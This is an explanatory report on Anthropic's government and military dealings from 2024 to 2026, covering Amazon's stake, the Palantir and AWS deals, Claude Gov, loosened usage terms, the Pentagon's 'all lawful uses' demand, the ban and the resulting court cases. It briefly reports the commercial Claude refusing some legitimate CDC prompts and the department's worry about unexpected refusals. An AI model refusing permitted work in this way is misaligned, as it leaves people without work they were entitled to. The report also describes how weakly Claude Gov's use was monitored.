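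The final prospectus put Amazon's holding at 14.6 percent, or 1.94 billion shares worth about $161 billion at the offering price, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by then. The first $8 billion and the $5 billion it paid at once in 2026 account for $13 billion of that, so the remaining roughly $5 billion was presumably part of the conditional $20 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the published contract ties Amazon's funding to units of computing capacity, but Anthropic blacked out the numbers.

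If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, its stake would rise to 23.6 percent. But the notes can convert only while its stake is 12 percent or less, and Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the share sale.

These shares give Amazon no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, places its business partners' shares in a non-voting class, and they generally become ordinary voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon therefore cannot use its shares to elect directors or outvote Anthropic's founders on whether to accept a military contract. Its influence comes from its role as a supplier and seller, through prices, chip deliveries and the conditions on future investment.

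### The overlap with the Palantir agreement

Anthropic also said in its November 22 announcement that government customers could use Claude through Amazon SageMaker in "the AWS Secret and Top Secret Cloud Regions", which are separate data centers for classified work. This went further than the Palantir release, which had described a system accredited only up to "secret". Anthropic again did not mention the restrictions in its Usage Policy.

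The evidence does not suggest that Amazon's investment depended on the military work, although the two November deals involved some of the same companies and the same AWS service. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic mentioned Palantir in announcing the investment, and Quartz, which covered both deals in one article, did not report that the companies had negotiated them together. AWS was already Anthropic's main cloud provider and already ran classified data centers, which is enough to explain its part in both deals. AWS still had a commercial interest in each, since it could charge for the computing whenever an agency used Claude on its servers.

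## How military use of Claude grew and ended, 2025 to 2026

Use of Claude spread through the US government during 2025, though the military still got it mainly through other companies' platforms. In April Anthropic joined FedStart, a Palantir program that lets software companies run their products in a Palantir environment the government has already approved. In June the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, cleared Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work.

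### Claude Gov, the $200 million agreement and Maven

Anthropic also built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It announced them in June 2025, but the Defense Department had been using them through partner platforms since March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic later brought against the department. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes models that handle classified information better, know more of the languages that agencies need, and refuse fewer requests about military operations or threats. The ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

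In July 2025 Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Defense Department's AI office, a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", brief the department on their technology and take part in simulated crises. All four contracts referred to refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

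Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this language casts doubt on the limits the companies say they place on military use. The phrase "autonomous systems" is broad enough to include both a drone that flies home on its own and one that chooses whom to kill, so it does not establish that Anthropic agreed to build the second kind. But it shows that the work had moved far from the document review and trend-spotting described in the 2024 press release.

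Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Futurism had mentioned when it criticized the 2024 deal. The June 2024 terms allowed intelligence analysis, and in Maven that analysis could lead directly to a strike.

### How the permitted uses widened

In June 2024 Anthropic had made an exception for foreign intelligence analysis but kept its other bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for the department's platform partners also permitted "offensive cyber operations" and "certain intelligence collection". In a February 26, 2026 statement, Amodei said the military was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other purposes (Anthropic, 2026). He excluded only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

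| | June 2024 terms | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Analysis allowed | Analysis and some collection allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations banned | Offensive operations allowed |
| Military planning | No exception; general policy banned "battlefield management" | Operational planning among current uses |
| Surveillance at home | "Domestic surveillance" banned | Mass surveillance of Americans banned |
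| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; rules for other weapons unclear |
| Models covered | ASL-2 only | Unclear |

Anthropic could argue that a lawful military cyberattack was never "malicious" and that this rule therefore changed less than it seems. The surveillance and weapons bans are harder to reconcile. Reading one American's private messages is domestic surveillance but not mass surveillance, and a missile that an officer aims and fires is a weapon but not an autonomous one. NBC News reported in a February 25 headline, which Anthropic's complaint cites, that the company would let the military use its systems for missile defense.

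Anthropic told the court that its policy had "always" prohibited the two uses it refused to allow. That is true, because the broader bans of 2024 covered both, but a reader could easily conclude that the rules had barely changed.

The terms changed sometime between June 2024 and January 2026, possibly in several steps. The court's statement of undisputed facts, the complaint's account of Anthropic's government work, and The Intercept's report on the contracts do not give a date for the change.

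It is also unclear whether the ASL-2 limit stayed in force. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so if the limit still applied, it would have kept the company's strongest models out of work that needed an exception from then on. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer and much more capable model, in April 2026. But Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and an agency may not need an exception to search its own software for flaws.

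### Venezuela, Iran and what Anthropic could see

The public record confirms that the military used Claude in operations, but contains little about which ones. A federal appeals court wrote in an April 2026 order that the department had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order at length.

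According to press reports citing unnamed sources, Claude played a part in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. The raid led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had objected. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who negotiated with the company, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a supplier of military software. The court's account doesn't name the operation or the supplier, or establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Michael cited no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the company's talks with the department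 concerned its two hard limits, "none of which relate to current operations".

In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept. The military's official account was less specific. It confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to a Fox News headline.

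On the first day of that war, a strike hit a school in Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US attack and counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike. He said he did not know, but that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines.

That was a correct reading of the rules. A strike that an officer approves is not fully autonomous, even if the intelligence behind it is wrong. Anthropic's rule covers whether a human decides, and the military is responsible for how good that decision is.

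The way the system worked also kept Amodei from knowing. Unlike the commercial service, Claude Gov only records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitoring cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, which let it support classified projects but did not let it see what users typed.

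### "All lawful uses"

The dispute began over a different product, GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. In fall 2025, while discussing putting Claude on the platform, the department asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". It then extended the demand to every deployment of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

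Anthropic gave different reasons for the two. On weapons, it argued that it had not trained or tested Claude to kill without human oversight, and that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. This argument could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". An agency may lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, too many for any staff to read. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person, a problem that gets worse as models improve. Permitting "all lawful uses" would allow such profiling until Congress changed the law.

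The department's central objection was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company for permission, in real time, if they needed an exception to one of the bans. Nobody would want to make such a call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty.

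There is also a democratic argument against Anthropic's position, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Anthropic answered that it sought no say in particular operations and would help the department move to another supplier. A supplier may normally refuse a sale on those terms. The department had less reason to fear an interruption than its rhetoric suggested, because a deployed model does not change and Anthropic cannot shut it down. It still had some reason to worry about refusals, because Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will do before the military receives it, and tests may not reveal every situation in which Claude will refuse.

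When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until the evening of February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

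### The ban and Amazon's position

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, this threatened Amazon's November 2024 agreement with Anthropic. AWS is a defense contractor, so Amazon would have had to choose between its military customers and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost its primary training partner. The formal designation, dated March 3, had a much narrower legal effect. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or through a contractor such as Palantir. Anthropic said that month that the designation could not affect contractors' unrelated business with the company.

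Amazon continued its partnership with Anthropic, whose new ten-year spending commitment to AWS began in May. Amazon's support in court was indirect. Industry Trade Associations (2026) is a brief for Anthropic from groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that represent industries in which Amazon is a leading member. Amazon also stayed in the military market after Anthropic's exit. DW reported that in May AWS agreed to put AI on the department's classified networks, as did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection.

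### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law, but she did not require the department to keep using Claude. On August 27 she ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government was also discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic, which it had called a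 threat. Lin found all of this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 it refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

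Because the laws differ, Anthropic could win one case and lose the other. But the courts also disagreed on the Constitution, which the D.C. Circuit found Hegseth had not violated. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to different threats. On that view, the 2018 law was never meant for a contract dispute with an American company.

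Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The government planned to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government's earlier appeal of her March order was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

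The department stopped using Claude despite both court cases. A government lawyer said the department meant to finish removing it by September 30, Outlook Business reported in *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On October 5 the BBC reported that the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. For the military, the arrangement that Anthropic and Palantir had announced in November 2024 ended after a little less than two years.

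### What became of the 2024 arguments

The skeptics on LessWrong were right that the agreement would extend beyond intelligence analysis and that the published terms left room for more exceptions. They were also right to doubt enforcement, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

Their prediction that the government would ignore a contractual ban remains untested. No public evidence shows that the military used Claude for either banned purpose, although Anthropic would have had difficulty detecting it. The department's long effort to remove the two bans suggests that it thought they might constrain it, or at least that it disliked having agreed to them.

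Anthropic loosened its rules considerably as its government business grew, then refused the last two changes. The commenter who expected it to permit weapons work once the work paid well enough was therefore partly right. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its refusal also counts against the fear that military work would leave it unable to disagree with the military.

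Hubinger's claim that nobody could stop the government from using AI held up well, since the department had seven replacement suppliers about two months after the ban. Tao Lin's point about delay also has some support, since a defense official admitted to Axios in February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind", and removing it took about seven months.

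The hope that Anthropic could win tighter restrictions by taking part fared worse, since its two bans lasted only as long as the department tolerated them. OpenAI told The Intercept that its own agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's stand might have influenced those terms. But Amodei, in a memo to staff, called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".
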